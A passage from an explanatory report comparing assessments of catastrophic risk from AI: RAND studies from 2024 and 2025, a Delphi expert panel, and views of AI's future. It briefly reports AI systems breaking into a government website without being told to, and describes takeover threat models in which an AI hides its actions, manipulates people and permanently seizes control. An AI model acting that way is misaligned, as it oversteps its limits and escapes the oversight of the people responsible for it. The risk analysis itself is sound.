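Several institutions have tried to judge the combined effect of these mechanisms. One found too little evidence that AI would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years, while a panel of experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years from some AI risks at about one in five. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the institutions asked different questions.

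### RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the two agencies, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It treats AI differently from the other five because AI has no physical effect of its own, and compares AI to fuel poured on a fire. A malicious person could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or AI could fail inside a system that people rely on.

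They thought AI was least likely to cause nuclear war by setting off a weapon itself, and much more likely to cause it by wrongly reporting an attack, leading a person to order a strike. For pandemics, they expected AI to spread dangerous knowledge but noted that an attacker would still need physical tools. Their environmental example was an AI system that maximised farm output and sped up deforestation because nobody had told it to value forests. They also thought AI could help people detect and reduce the risks from pandemics, asteroids and climate change.

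Willis and colleagues found "simply inadequate evidence" that these added dynamics would lead to global catastrophe within the 30 years. They called the likelihood "deeply uncertain" rather than low, using a term for cases where analysts can't agree on the right model or probabilities. They expected the risk from AI to grow over the next decade, but couldn't say by how much.

Some of what they relied on has changed since 2024.

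| Premise in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing AI systems each handle a single kind of mental task | The strongest systems do research, write software and carry out long tasks as agents |
| Rapid progress might be a passing phase | Progress has stayed rapid |
| Little empirical evidence exists | Trials have measured AI's help with laboratory work and its power to persuade, but not its effect on catastrophes |
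| Attackers need physical tools as well as knowledge | Still true, though AI agents now run experiments in at least one laboratory |
| An executive order makes developers share safety test results with the government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

These changes make the 2024 judgement less reassuring, especially about biology. Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, have since taken a more pessimistic view, but not all RAND researchers are more worried. In November 2025 a RAND newsletter featured an article that examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that AI probably wouldn't cause one.

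If AI mainly amplifies other hazards, then the plans for responding to and recovering from those hazards apply to AI too. Stored food, for example, would be just as useful after a nuclear war that AI had helped to start. So the assessment by Willis and colleagues was weak, even in 2024, where it said that such planning didn't apply to AI because the routes to catastrophe were too uncertain.

### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

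RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, addresses the much narrower question of whether AI could succeed in killing everyone. It doesn't assess whether AI would try, and it doesn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

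| Scenario | Could it cause extinction? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Probably not | More than the world's 12,000 or so warheads, which couldn't hit everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
| Pathogens | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | Several pathogens that together killed nearly everyone infected, rapid worldwide release, and a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
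| Geoengineering | Plausibly, but with great difficulty | Secret production of a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide |

In the pathogen scenario, a disease would have to kill almost everyone to cause extinction. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 survivors, the disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

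The geoengineering scenario needs a smaller mass of material than the plastic people produce every year. The gases would last for hundreds or thousands of years and could make all of Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change wouldn't do this, because people could move towards the poles.

An AI system would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing human extinction, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. People using AI to attack would supply the goal themselves, but they would still have to complete the plan without the society that had supported them.

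According to passages quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site, the study considers extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody intends it. The study adds that a determined attacker might combine methods, in which case a pathogen might not have to be as deadly as one used alone.

If that is right, a false alarm that started a nuclear war could kill billions of people without causing extinction. But the study gives little reason to worry less about global catastrophes short of extinction, or about a collapse from which survivors never recovered. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects on different grounds in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI system that had permanently taken control could spend as long as it needed hunting down survivors. This objection is serious where AI is itself the hazard, but much weaker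 where the attackers are human, since they would be living through the same disaster as their victims.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, looked only five years ahead. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their minds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

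The experts rated the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk, with each expert rating only the kinds they knew about. For each kind, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the risks rated most severe.

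| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and all 24 still had at least a 5% chance if new measures were taken.

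These numbers depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. For comparison, Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same answer as one who expected an engineered plague. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of the world's population, and the median forecasts for 2030 were no higher than 1%. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the institute reported medians.

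The panel may also have been unusually worried. Many people who answer surveys about AI risk are already concerned about it, and these experts rated the subjects they worked on. They had no shared definition of "pragmatic" measures, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the term open. They also disagreed on priorities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

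The ratings can't be combined into one chance of catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 85%. If all 18 described the same events, it would be 10%. The risks probably overlap in part, since one AI-designed weapon built during an arms race could fall under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competition at once. The study also asked only about harm, so an expert who expected AI to prevent more pandemics than it caused couldn't record that.

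### Three views of what AI is

Different questions don't explain all of the disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists traces much of the rest to three views of AI's future.

People who hold the "mirage" view think AI is overhyped and that its present limits will mostly persist. They compare it to cryptocurrency or to earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. Others see AI as a powerful but "normal" technology like electricity, which changes the world over decades as institutions reorganise around it. People who hold the "autonomous power" view think AI may soon have abilities and aims that no longer follow from what people want, so they consider comparisons with earlier technologies misleading.

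These views lead to different expectations about the same hazard.

| View | Risk of an engineered pandemic | Risk of nuclear war in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Hardly changes, because AI gives little help to attackers or vaccine makers | Rises if leaders trust a warning tool that doesn't work |
| Normal technology | Rises or falls moderately, depending on whether attackers or health agencies adopt AI sooner | Rises or falls moderately, depending on whether leaders become too trusting as false alarms get rarer |
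| Autonomous power | Could rise or fall enormously within years, as AI designs pathogens and cures beyond any human expert's ability | Could rise enormously if AI exposes hidden missiles, or if a state fears that a rival's AI soon will |

Weaker AI isn't always safer. A system that knows no useful biology can't help anyone make a virus, but a convincing sales pitch might still lead a military to buy a bad warning system.

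People with these views also interpret a lack of evidence differently. Some want to see harm, or at least failures, in real use before they expect a catastrophe. Others extrapolate from trends in AI's abilities, or argue that the worst risks could arrive before anyone has solid evidence of them. Willis and colleagues found little evidence and declined to predict a catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to improve faster than researchers can study it might find the same lack of evidence alarming.

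Their assessment is closest to the normal-technology view. They argued that weaknesses in economies and governments, rather than revolutionary abilities in AI, would determine whether AI's disruption of them became catastrophic. RAND's 2025 study considered an extreme version of the autonomous-power view, in which an AI system tries to kill everyone, and examined what that system would need. The Delphi panel's main worries came from both views, since people can use AI to build weapons and AI systems can cause harm that nobody intended.

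The mirage view has become hard to defend as a general account of AI, now that AI systems solve famous mathematical problems and have broken into a government website without being told to. It is still useful for judging a particular product that someone is selling. In the Colorado trial, for instance, officials liked their AI assistant even though it didn't improve their work or speed it up.

The choice between the other two views may depend on the hazard. One attacker can adopt AI much faster than a whole health system can, so it is consistent to expect that what attackers can do will change quickly while how well governments protect people will change slowly.

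### Hazards and mechanisms together

The next table shows whether AI raises or lowers the risk from each hazard (including the expected harm), how strong the evidence is, and roughly how long the effect takes to play out. Evidence is "good" if somebody has measured an important step in real events, "some" if experiments or records cover part of the path, and "little" if the case rests on arguments, models or simulations. A dash means there is too little to rate.

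| Mechanism | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | Natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster technological change | Raises; little; decades | Raises at first; little; years | Mixed; little; decades | Lowers; little; decades |
| Direct use by attackers, defenders or industry | Mixed; little; minutes to years | Raises at first; some; years | Mixed; some; decades | Lowers; little; decades |
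| Governments' abilities | – | Mixed; some; weeks | – | Mixed; some; weeks |
| What publics and leaders believe | Mixed; little; minutes | Mixed; some; weeks | Mixed; little; decades | – |
| Relations between states | Probably raises; little; years | Mixed; little; years | Mixed; little; decades | – |
| Response and recovery | Mixed; little; years | Mixed; little; months | Lowers; some; days | Lowers; good; days |

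The only "good" rating is for forecasting storms and floods, and even there researchers have measured better forecasts, not lives saved. For every other pair, at least one important step is a guess. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest.

Subtracting the number of "lowers" cells from the number of "raises" cells wouldn't show AI's overall effect on risk, because the ratings don't include the size of each effect. A small change in the risk from pandemics could outweigh everything in the last column. Some cells concern the chance of a disaster, while others concern the harm it does. Some also overlap, because AI that helps astronomers find asteroids, for example, belongs in both of the first two rows.

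Even with exact numbers, adding the cells could give the wrong answer, because one effect can change the size of another. In the earlier contact-tracing example, the share of exposed people who isolate would have risen from 42% to 56% with better tracing alone, and fallen to 30% with the loss of trust alone. Those changes add up to a gain of two percentage points, but when both happened the share fell by two points, to 40%.
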